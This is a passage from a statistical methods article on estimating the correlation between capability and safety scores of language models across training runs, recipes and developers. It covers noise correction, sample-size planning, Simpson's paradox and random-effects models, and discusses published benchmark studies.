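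2. The other estimated reliability is below 1, so the squared corrected correlation is at least the squared observed correlation divided by the estimated reliability.
3. The average of 1/t over values of t close to zero is infinite, because the integral of 1/t from zero upwards is infinite.

Estimating the observed correlation and the reliabilities from separate training runs does not help, because the problem is entirely in the denominator. The proof does not assume normal distributions.

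The probability of an estimated reliability near zero falls exponentially with the number of units, so the correction works well with many units or high reliability. The running example has only eight runs, and its estimated reliability for safety would be negative about 8% of the time and between 0 and 0.2 another 6% of the time. With an estimate between 0 and 0.2, correcting for noise in safety alone would multiply the observed correlation by more than 2.2, instead of the correct 1.25.

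Cutting off the estimates at −1 and 1 makes the error finite but leaves many estimates at those limits. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, the mean squared error was 0.52 with this fix and 0.12 with no correction at all.

### Correcting only after a significance test

Li and Ni propose a more cautious procedure:

1. Test whether the units really differ on each metric, using the ratio of MSB to MSW and a significance level of 10%.
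2. If either metric fails the test, report the observed correlation and state that it is uncorrected.
3. If both pass, divide by upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities instead of the estimates. Each bound has a 90% chance of being at least as high as the true reliability.

Dividing by a larger number gives a smaller correction. With normally distributed noise, there is at least an 80% chance that the corrected correlation is no further from zero than one corrected with the true reliabilities.

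They tested the procedure in simulations with a true correlation of 0.4, three replicates per unit and a reliability of 0.2 for both averages. The table shows mean squared errors:

| Units | No correction | Spearman's correction, cut off at ±1 | Li and Ni's procedure | Share left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
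| 500 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |

With 500 units, the procedure more than halved the error. With 100 or fewer, it did about as well as no correction, mainly because it usually left the correlation uncorrected. In the settings tested, its error was never more than 0.01 above the error with no correction. A method that sets a minimum reliability by simulation did better with 50 units and a true correlation of 0.8, with an error of 0.29 compared with 0.42 for the procedure.

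The simulations never had fewer than 20 units, and most had much lower reliabilities than the running example. By the same formulas, a developer with eight runs and four replicates would make a correction in roughly 60% of experiments. If the mean squares were exactly as expected, the upper bounds would be 0.92 for capability and 0.86 for safety, and the procedure would move the observed correlation only from −0.43 to −0.48. It could never multiply an observed correlation by more than about 1.24, while the full correction requires a factor of 1.40. With so few runs, the procedure prevents absurd estimates but leaves most of the shrinkage uncorrected.

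The confidence bounds assume that the noise has the same variance for every unit. Refusal rates near 100% break this assumption, because the runs that refuse most also have the least noise. In Li and Ni's simulations, when the noise variance depended strongly on the score, a bound meant to hold 90% of the time held only 79% to 84% of the time. Li and Ni check for this dependence by computing a rank correlation between each unit's average and its noise variance, and they use a wider bound if the correlation's absolute value exceeds 0.5. With eight runs, a correlation that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

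The procedure also produces no confidence interval for the true correlation. Li and Ni tried an interval based on Fieller's 1954 method, which contained the true correlation more often than intended. At a reliability of 0.2, its average width was about 1.9, nearly the whole range from −1 to 1.

### Deciding what counts as a replicate

Before correcting a correlation, an analyst has to decide which repeats to average over. Li and Ni suggest treating a feature of the evaluation, such as the exact wording of the instructions, as a replicate if the reported result doesn't mention it and its versions are interchangeable. A feature the result mentions, such as the number of solved examples in the prompt, defines a separate metric.

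Li and Ni use ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, to show how averaging over the wrong feature can mislead. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two settings would put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hide the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, but 15 of them involved the same Llama model. On ARC-Easy, that model's drop disappeared when the solved examples were presented as earlier turns of a chat, so the reversals mostly reflect one model's poor performance with one prompt format.

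### Intervals for a correlation from a few runs

Even with perfect evaluations, a correlation from eight runs is very imprecise. The sampling distribution of a correlation is skewed, so the usual interval relies on a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

If both metrics are normally distributed across N runs, z is approximately normal with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(N − 3). An estimated correlation of −0.6 corresponds to a z of −0.69. With eight runs, the standard error is 0.45, so the 95% interval for z is −1.57 to +0.18, which converts back to a correlation of −0.92 to +0.18. The data would be consistent with anything from a nearly perfect trade-off between capability and safety to no trade-off.

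The next table gives intervals for an estimate of −0.6 with noiseless evaluation, and for an observed correlation of −0.43 that Spearman's correction turns into −0.6:

| Runs | Noiseless evaluation | Four replicates per run, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.92 to +0.18 | −1 to +0.55 |
| 20 | −0.82 to −0.21 | −1 to +0.02 |
| 50 | −0.75 to −0.39 | −0.88 to −0.24 |
| 100 | −0.71 to −0.46 | −0.81 to −0.36 |

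For the right-hand column, we find the interval for −0.43, divide both ends by 0.716 and cut off anything below −1. This treats the reliabilities as known, but they are also estimates, so the true uncertainty is larger, especially with eight runs.

Estimating an average takes far fewer runs than estimating a correlation. Chang and colleagues report that the standard error of a recipe's average failure rate on jailbreaks is 3.44 points when estimated from one model and 1.99 points when estimated from three pretraining runs. For a correlation, the standard error of Fisher's z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of runs. This is undefined for three runs, so Fisher's z gives no confidence interval.

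### How many runs can detect a trade-off

To detect a correlation with 80% probability in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs needed is approximately

N = [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ z]² + 3

where z is the transformed value of the correlation that the developer expects to observe. For −0.6, which the developer would observe with noiseless evaluation, this gives 20 runs. With four replicates per run and independent noise, the expected observed correlation is −0.43, and the developer needs 41. If the noise correlation is +0.3, the expected value is −0.35 and the number rises to 63.

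Spearman's correction does not reduce these numbers. It divides the estimate and both ends of its interval by the same factor, so an interval that included zero before the correction still includes it afterwards.

With eight runs, the test would detect a run-level correlation of −0.6 about 34% of the time with noiseless evaluation and 18% of the time with four replicates. Even a correlation of −1 between the run effects would be significant only about half the time with four replicates, because noise would shrink the observed correlation to −0.72 on average, just past the significance threshold of −0.71.

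A significant result from such a small experiment would also exaggerate the trade-off. Any observed correlation that passes the threshold of 0.71 would be at least 0.99 in size after dividing by 0.716. A developer who corrected only significant results would therefore always find an almost perfect correlation, even though the true value in the example is −0.6. Reporting every estimate with its interval avoids this selection effect.

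Some analysts prefer a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the runs and is less sensitive to outliers. The most common one is also named after Spearman but is a different idea from his correction. It is biased towards zero in small samples. With eight runs and a correlation of −0.6 between normally distributed metrics, the true rank correlation is −0.58, but the estimates average −0.52. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use a formula from 1948 that removes the bias:

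unbiased estimate = [(N + 1) × rank correlation − 3 × Kendall's tau] ÷ (N − 2)

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of runs that both metrics put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In one experiment, the unbiased formula was as accurate with 32 cases as the ordinary one with 96. That experiment averaged thousands of correlations, which removes most of the random error but leaves the bias. For a single correlation from eight runs, a bias of 0.06 is small compared with the random error.

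### More runs or more replicates

A developer can make a trade-off easier to detect by training more runs or by evaluating each run more often. The best balance depends on how much a run costs relative to one replicate of both evaluations. This table applies the formula for 80% power to the running example with independent noise. Costs are in units of one replicate.

| Replicates per run | Runs needed | Cost if training is free | Cost if training a run costs 10 | Cost if training a run costs 100 |
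|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 | 1,540 | 14,140 |
| 2 | 68 | 136 | 816 | 6,936 |
| 4 | 41 | 164 | 574 | 4,264 |
| 8 | 30 | 240 | 540 | 3,240 |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 650 | 2,900 |
| 32 | 22 | 704 | 924 | 2,904 |

If training is free, the cheapest design has two replicates per run. The best number rises to about seven when training a run costs as much as 10 replicates, and to about 20 when it costs as much as 100. When training is much more expensive than evaluation, a good approximation is

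best number of replicates ≈ √[c × (σ₁²/τ₁² + σ₂²/τ₂²)]

where c is the cost of training a run divided by the cost of a replicate. The expression in the inner brackets is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 in the running example. Totals change little near the optimum, so a rough guess at the variance components is good enough for choosing the number of replicates. The number of runs is much more sensitive to such a guess, because it also depends on the unknown correlation. If the run-level correlation were −0.3 instead of −0.6, the developer would need 85 runs even with noiseless evaluation.

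Vary and colleagues analyse a case where adding a unit takes as much compute as adding a replicate. They study data attribution, the task of predicting how a model's outputs would change if it had been trained on different data. To test a prediction method, researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data, usually with several seeds per subset, and correlate the predictions with each subset's average result. The subsets are the units and the seeds are the replicates, and each seed requires one full retraining.

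They derive limits on the error for a given budget of retrainings. If researchers only average the seeds, they need more and more seeds per subset to reduce the shrinkage, which leaves less of the budget for new subsets. At the best balance, the limit is inversely proportional to the cube root of the budget, so halving the limit takes eight times as many retrainings. If researchers instead estimate the noise variance and correct for it, two seeds per subset are enough and the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the budget, so halving it takes four times as many.

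Their experiments used an image classifier and two small language models, BERT and GPT-2. The noise variance was 3.43 times the variance between subsets for the classifier, but 0.19 and 0.39 times for the language models. They matched the accuracy of the standard five-seed method with two to five times fewer retrainings by correcting results from two seeds. For the classifier, correcting results from two seeds left much less bias than averaging results from 20.

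This success is compatible with Li and Ni's proof of an infinite error because Vary and colleagues keep the error finite by cutting off their estimates at −1 and 1 and returning zero if the estimated variance between subsets isn't positive. They had at least 300 subsets in each experiment and corrected for noise in only one of the two variables. The advice to use two replicates and spend the rest of the budget on new units therefore makes sense for large experiments in which replicates are as expensive as units. A developer whose replicates cost much less than training should use more of them.

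### The price of repeating pretraining

The difference in compute is largest if each run repeats pretraining. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter language models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the seed for the initial weights. Chang and colleagues put each run at about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so all ten would have taken about 150,000 hours. If a safety metric and a capability metric correlated at −0.6 across these models, the 95% interval would be −0.89 to +0.05 even with noiseless evaluation.

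Suppose one replicate of both evaluations takes 15 A100-hours, a thousandth of the time a training run takes. With four replicates per run, the running example needs 41 runs and about 617,000 hours. With 57 replicates per run, the number the approximation gives, it needs 21 runs and about 333,000 hours, which is little more than half as many hours. More replicates can't bring the number of runs below 20, so the total can't fall below 300,000 hours.

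Repeating an evaluation doesn't reduce the number of training runs needed if it gives the same answers every time. Madaan and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions by checking which answer the model gave the highest probability, which involves no random sampling. Kirouane and Petrocheilos always took the model's most probable next word, which also removes the randomness. With evaluations like these, the only way to estimate the correlation more precisely on a fixed benchmark is to do more training runs.

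The choice of metric also matters, because a correlation can only be estimated if the metric varies between runs. Across the ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained, the standard deviation of the final score was 1.75 points on the programming test HumanEval, but only 0.12 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On the knowledge test MMLU it was 0.49, but the average score was 25.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the differences between runs probably had little to do with knowledge. Madaan and colleagues recommend a version of MMLU in which the model scores the text of each answer instead of its letter, which raised the average to 37.5% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.12. A smaller spread between seeds makes it easier to compare two training recipes but harder to estimate a run-level correlation.

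Repeating only post-training costs much less, and using small models lowers the cost further. Chang and colleagues post-trained 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. That is more than the 140 runs the running example needs with a single replicate, but only six of the models share any one recipe. To estimate the correlation within one recipe, a developer would need a similar number of runs of that recipe alone, or 20 to 40 runs with several evaluations each.

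## Correlation across different models and across repeated runs of one recipe

Most published correlations between safety and capability come from comparing finished models from different developers. Each model has its own recipe, and the researchers usually have only one training run of it. Even a strong, precisely measured correlation of this kind can have the opposite sign to the correlation across runs within every recipe.

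### Opposite signs in the same runs

Suppose three recipes have different averages. The runs of each recipe vary around its averages as in the running example, with standard deviations of 2 points for capability and 4 points for safety, and a correlation of −0.6 between the two.

| | Average capability | Average safety | Correlation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 50% | 60% | −0.6 |
| Recipe B | 60% | 70% | −0.6 |
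| Recipe C | 70% | 80% | −0.6 |
| All runs pooled | 60% | 70% | +0.81 |

The pooled covariance is the covariance of the recipe averages plus the covariance within recipes. If each recipe has the same number of runs, the recipe averages have a variance of 200/3, or 66.7, on both metrics. They rise in step, so their covariance is also 66.7. Adding the within-recipe values gives

pooled correlation = (66.7 − 4.8) ÷ √[(66.7 + 4) × (66.7 + 16)] = +0.81

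This uses the true run effects. With averages of four replicates and independent noise, it would be +0.76.

The pooled correlation contains almost no information about the correlation within a recipe. Differences between recipes account for 94% of the variance in capability and 81% of the variance in safety. The pooled correlation would be +0.77 if the within-recipe correlation were −1, and +0.98 if it were +1.

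The result depends on how far apart the recipes are:

| Gap between neighbouring recipes, on both metrics | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 points | −0.60 |
| 2.7 points | 0.00 |
| 5 points | +0.46 |
| 10 points | +0.81 |
| 20 points | +0.95 |

A researcher who samples very different models will therefore find a stronger positive correlation than one who samples similar models, even if every recipe behaves the same way.

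The between-recipe correlation shows whether more capable models tend to be safer, which helps in deciding which safety problems need work of their own and which are likely to shrink as models improve. The within-recipe correlation shows whether more capable runs of the same recipe tend to be safer, which a developer needs to know when choosing which run to release. Using one in place of the other can lead to serious mistakes. A line fitted to the pooled data would predict that the most capable of eight runs is 2.5 points safer than its recipe's average, when it is actually 3.4 points less safe.

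Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in measurements of language models. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tests whether the similarity of two languages inside a model predicts how well training in one carries over to the other. The correlation is between +0.37 and +0.60 within each of three models, but −0.18 when all 396 cases are pooled. The pooled correlation is negative because the model with the highest average similarity had the worst average performance.

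The choice of models can also reverse the sign of a correlation. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a reasoning test. The correlation was about +0.5 across 4,576 models on a public leaderboard but −0.64 in a curated subset of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size.

### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, the best-known study of safety and capability across models, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. A developer can raise the score on such a benchmark by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

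Their method has three steps:

1. Score every model on 12 capability benchmarks and put the benchmarks on a common scale.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's value on this sum is its capability score.
3. Reverse any safety benchmark where lower is safer, then compute the rank correlation between safety and the capability score across models.

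The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variance across benchmarks among 26 chat models, and for 78.3% among 27 base models. Ren and colleagues also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, which they could obtain or estimate for 21 of the chat models. Some of their results for chat models are:

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
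|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 | +0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the attacks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

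About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

With 26 models, the 95% interval for the negative jailbreak correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.1, so the data don't show that more capable models are worse at resisting these attacks. The negative WMDP correlation is nearly automatic, because the benchmark is a knowledge test with the score reversed.

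A metric's correlation with accuracy can depend as much on its formula as on what it measures. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, so it rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

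The models ranged from a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and differed in developer, size and generation. The correlations therefore describe how safety scores changed as models became more capable, and a developer can't use them to determine whether the most capable run of one recipe is also the safest.

A commenter called shash42 raised a related objection under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post that summarizes the paper. More capable models usually came out later, when developers had more safety research to draw on. A positive correlation might therefore reflect extra safety work rather than an effect of capability. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive without any change to the benchmark. A researcher could also lower a correlation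 by including more models with strong safety training.

In reply, adamk, one of the post's authors, agreed that the correlations don't show a causal connection and that they depend on the set of models. He defended them as a practical first step towards learning which safety problems will persist as models grow. He also thought the method made most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even from the same family. The team had emphasized this idea more in an earlier draft, but found smaller and less consistent differences between base and chat models than they expected.

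Comparing models within one family removes differences between developers, but the models still differ in size and often in release date. Only repeated runs of one recipe hold both fixed.

### Several kinds of safety

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covered newer models and more benchmarks, and also found that the relationship between safety and capability depends on the kind of safety. The study collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Capability benchmarks ranked the models in similar orders, whether or not they claimed to measure the same ability. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they claimed to measure the same thing. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was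 strongly negative, so more capable models tended to score worse.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether a benchmark's scoring method affects these correlations. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, pairs that both used a language model as judge tended to correlate strongly. Whether two benchmarks shared a judge format predicted their correlation better than whether they shared a subject. Part of a published correlation between safety and capability could therefore come from judges that give higher scores to the same style of answer in both tests.

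One set of safety benchmarks may need several scores to summarize it. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. For each benchmark, they fitted

P(safe answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability on that benchmark, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. They then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 models with a valid score on every prompt. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three explained 77%:

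- Refusal strictness covers refusing harmful requests and, at the other end, answering harmless ones.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and a test based on health questions.

Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) and a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also tended to refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. The correlation between refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones was −0.67 to −0.77.

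The number of factors is less certain than the refusal trade-off, since one version of the test for choosing that number selected two instead of three. The sample also includes several models from families such as Llama and Qwen, so it has fewer than 134 independent cases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per prompt at temperature 0 and had no capability benchmarks. Their results still show why a single safety–capability correlation can mislead. Capability could be related to truthfulness but not to strictness, or the reverse. The factors describe differences between models, and repeated runs of one recipe might not differ along the same three.

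Researchers disagree about which metrics measure capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how inclined models are towards dangerous actions. It uses a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, as a measure of capability, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between this rating and safety. Ren and colleagues instead used an earlier version of the same ranking as a safety benchmark, listed under alignment, and found a correlation of 0.62 with capability.

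### The July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Small samples of models can suggest trade-offs that don't exist. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from nine developers. One, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. Another, AgentHarm, gives the model harmful tasks and measures how much of them it completes.

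Across seven models, the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognized as harmless had a correlation of −0.64 with its safety on AgentHarm, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Both metrics measure safety, so the apparent trade-off was between two kinds of safety. The seven-model estimate was not strong evidence of a trade-off, because its 95% interval runs from about −0.94 to +0.22. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value, which is about what chance would produce if the two metrics were unrelated.

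The correlation between the safety metric R-Judge and the capability metric MMLU, a knowledge test, also fell, from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 in 20 models.

#### Adjusting for capability

Two safety metrics can be correlated because both depend on capability. To control for capability, Wang and colleagues averaged each model's standardized scores on MMLU and GPQA, a science test. They ranked the models on this average and on both safety metrics, used the capability ranks to predict each set of safety ranks, and correlated the prediction errors. This partial correlation measures whether models that are safer than their capability predicts on one metric also tend to be safer than predicted on the other.

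After this adjustment, AgentHarm had a correlation of +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so some agreement is expected. None of the three safety benchmarks with enough models had a significant adjusted correlation with success at ordinary agent tasks. However, with about 20 models, the study could have missed sizeable correlations.

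MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge and don't cover skills such as planning or using tools, so the adjustment may not remove all of the effect of capability. This matters for AgentHarm because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a less capable agent can score as safer without refusing more often.

#### Resampling by developer

Models from one developer often share data, methods and safety policies, so 19 models may provide much less information than 19 independent ones. Wang and colleagues therefore resampled whole developers. They drew eight developers with replacement, kept all the models from each one drawn, and recomputed the correlation, repeating this for every possible draw. The resulting interval for the correlation of +0.72 was +0.17 to +0.97. A test that treated the models as independent gave a p-value of 0.0005, which makes the result look much more certain.

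Desai and colleagues resampled whole model families for the same reason, just as Reveron-Fonseca resampled whole seeds.

#### One run per benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran each benchmark once per model, so they couldn't measure how much a score would change if they repeated the evaluation. They did estimate the error from the limited number of items or sampled decisions. For the five metrics they checked, the standard error for the least precisely measured model was between 13% and 25% of the standard deviation across models. This implies a reliability of at least about 0.94, compared with 0.31 for a single safety score in the running example.

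Correcting for noise would therefore barely change the correlations, unless rerunning an evaluation adds a lot of variation that the estimate leaves out. The main limit is the number of independent models and developers.

#### Correlations within a developer

In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues expanded the comparison to about 40 models from 12 developers. Nearly all of the models had scores on two safety metrics, one for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and one for resisting jailbreaks. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 in the original 21 models and −0.16 in the larger set. For jailbreak resistance, the correlation with capability rose from +0.08 to +0.34. The interval for each change included zero.

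Six developers had at least four models each:

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | 30 | −0.14 | +0.26 |

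The samples are too small to conclude that capability and safety are positively related at OpenAI and Anthropic but negatively related at Mistral. With four models and no real relationship, a perfect correlation in one direction or the other occurs one time in 12. The table has six correlations from four models each, so the chance of at least one perfect correlation would be roughly 40%.

Even precise estimates would not give the run-level correlation, because a developer's models differ in size, training data and safety training, and so come from different recipes.

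### Why release date and compute confound the correlation

Suppose recipes A, B and C are one developer's releases in three consecutive years. Each year the developer used more compute, which raised capability by 10 points, and did more safety work, which raised safety by 10 points. The pooled correlation would be +0.81 even if the extra capability had no effect on safety. Release date confounds this correlation because it is related to both metrics. In this simple case, adjusting for it removes the differences between recipes and leaves the within-recipe correlation of −0.6.

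This confounding also affects capability benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its database. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so models rank in a similar order even on benchmarks that test different skills.

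Epoch warns that the models behind these figures are few and were not selected at random. Some pairs of benchmarks may have only five models in common, and a rank correlation across five models is significant at the 5% level only if both benchmarks rank them in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order. Release dates also affect the correlations, because newer models usually have more compute and do better on almost everything. One of Epoch's benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any other test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from another test's. The table of gaps between recipes shows the same effect.

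Adjusting for date or compute is harder with real data. Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between compute and the capability score for base models. After adjusting for compute, only about 7% of the variance in capability ranks would remain, and much of that could be measurement error. Most benchmarks also correlate nearly as strongly with compute as with capability, so we can't tell from the data which of the two matters. Adjusting for compute also changes the question to whether the more capable of two models with equal compute is safer. That excludes capability gained by adding compute, which is the main way developers have made models more capable.

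Desai and colleagues took a simpler approach and repeated their analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024. The main patterns held in both periods, so they don't depend on comparing old models with new ones. Each period still contains models of very different sizes.

Comparing a model with itself holds its release date, compute and developer constant. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 models in 10 languages. Across the 100 combinations, accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU had a correlation of −0.47 with attack success rate, so greater capability went with greater safety. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. Nearly all of the relationship therefore came from differences between models and between languages. The study compared languages rather than training runs, but subtracting each recipe's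 average from its runs' scores would similarly leave only the differences within recipes.

### Adding levels for developer and model family

Subtracting averages separates two levels. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) does this for 21 versions of datasets from seven families. For one of its metrics, the correlation with usefulness is 0.89 across the family averages and 0.52 within families. With more levels, or unequal numbers of models, it is easier to extend the joint model of capability and safety:

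score = overall average + developer effect + family effect + recipe effect + run effect + replicate noise

Each effect is a pair of numbers, one for capability and one for safety, with its own variances and correlation. The levels are nested, so the covariance across all models is the sum of the covariances at each level. The correlation can change sign between levels, as it does between recipes and runs in the synthetic example.

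| Level | What a negative correlation would mean | What the data must include |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developers with more capable models have less safe ones | Several developers, with several families each |
| Family | A developer's more capable families are less safe | Several recipes per family |
| Recipe | More capable versions within a family are less safe | Several training runs per recipe |
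| Run | More capable runs of the same recipe are less safe | Several replicates per run |

A typical leaderboard has one run of each recipe and one evaluation of each run. Each score therefore combines the recipe effect, the run effect and noise, and no statistical method can separate them, however many models are added.

In the R package brms, the model for paired replicates is

```
brm(bf(mvbind(capability, safety) ~ release_date +
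         (1 |a| developer) + (1 |b| family) +
         (1 |c| recipe)    + (1 |r| run)) +
    set_rescor(TRUE), data = d)
```

Every family, recipe and run needs a unique name. The letters work as in the earlier brms model, giving one capability–safety correlation per level, and the last line estimates the noise correlation. Including the release date removes steady progress over time from the higher levels, but doesn't affect the run-level correlation if all runs of a recipe have the same date. The estimates for developers will be rough, because even a study with 40 models may have only a dozen developers.

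*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) fits a large random-effects model to more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six capability benchmarks. Many of the entries were modified copies of a few base models, so treating them as independent would be pseudoreplication. The random-effects model includes effects for the benchmark and for each entry's architecture, contributor, and type of post-training or deployment. These effects are crossed rather than nested, because a contributor can submit models with several architectures and many contributors can use the same one.

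Contributors accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than architecture or type of deployment. Hardy and colleagues caution against reading this as the effect of particular people, because it also reflects differences in training, documentation and the availability of models, which the leaderboard doesn't record separately.

They also let the effect of model size vary between groups:

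score = average + (β + group slopes) × log(size) + group effects + noise

The ratio β² ÷ (β² + total variance of the group slopes), where β is the average slope, measures how well one slope describes all groups. A value of 1 means they all share the same slope. The ratio was only 0.53 for the ordinary benchmark scores, so the standard deviation of the slopes was almost as large as the average slope. It rose to 0.97 for a general ability factor estimated from the individual questions. A study of safety could similarly use varying slopes to test whether safety rises with capability at some developers and falls at others.

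Estimating correlations between and within recipes requires several recipes with several runs each. The jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues has this structure, with 25 recipes and six models per recipe. If each of the 150 models also had a capability score, and if the within-recipe correlation were the same for every recipe, an analyst could subtract the recipe averages and pool the residuals. The standard error of Fisher's z would then be between about 0.09 and 0.14, depending on how much of the variation came from pretraining, compared with 0.45 for eight runs of a single recipe. The assumption of a common correlation would be hard to check, because six models are too few to estimate each recipe's correlation separately.

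## When training runs are not exchangeable

Random-effects models assume that training runs are exchangeable, so their labels don't matter. Training projects often break this assumption because developers build several models on one base model, discard runs that look bad and change settings partway through. Some recipes also seem to produce a behaviour in only some runs. Any of these can distort the estimated correlation between capability and safety, and some can reverse its sign.

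### De Finetti's theorem

Let zᵢ stand for all the scores of run i, which in the running example means four capability scores and four safety scores. The runs are exchangeable if

(z₁, z₂, …, z_N) has the same joint distribution as (z_π(1), z_π(2), …, z_π(N))

for every reordering π of the run numbers. All of a run's scores move together. Moving only the safety scores would pair one run's safety with another run's capability, and the definition does not cover that case. Exchangeable runs can therefore have any run-level correlation.

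The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1930s what exchangeability implies for a sequence that could continue forever. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, state his theorem in its general form: there is a random probability distribution, Θ, and once we know Θ, the observations are independent draws from it. For training runs, this gives two steps:

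1. Draw Θ, the recipe's distribution of scores.
2. Draw each run's scores independently from Θ.

For any particular recipe Θ is fixed, but the developer doesn't know it, and the first step represents that uncertainty.

A random-effects model has the same two steps. It treats run effects as independent draws from a distribution with an unknown mean and covariance matrix, and the run-level correlation is a property of that distribution. Assuming that the distribution is normal is an extra step that does not follow from the theorem.

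The theorem requires that the eight runs could be the start of an infinite sequence. This is plausible if the data, code and settings stay fixed and the developer draws each seed at random, because a ninth run would then be produced in the same way as the first eight.

### Exchangeable runs need not be independent

Suppose that before training anything, a developer estimates a recipe's average refusal rate at 80%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Individual runs vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the running example. If the first run has a long-run rate of 86%, the developer should raise the estimate for the second run too, because the recipe's true average is probably above 80%.

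Lin and colleagues show that the covariance between any two observations equals the variance of Θ's mean. This variance is 9 here, so the correlation between two runs is 9 ÷ (9 + 16) = 0.36, and the forecast for the second run rises from 80% to 82.2%. If the developer knew the recipe's average, the correlation would be zero.

Treating exchangeable observations as independent can badly understate uncertainty. In one illustration by Lin and colleagues, 2,000 pass/fail answers share an unknown success probability drawn from a beta distribution centred on 50%. The average of the answers has a standard deviation of about 5.1 percentage points, whereas the formula for independent answers gives 1.1.

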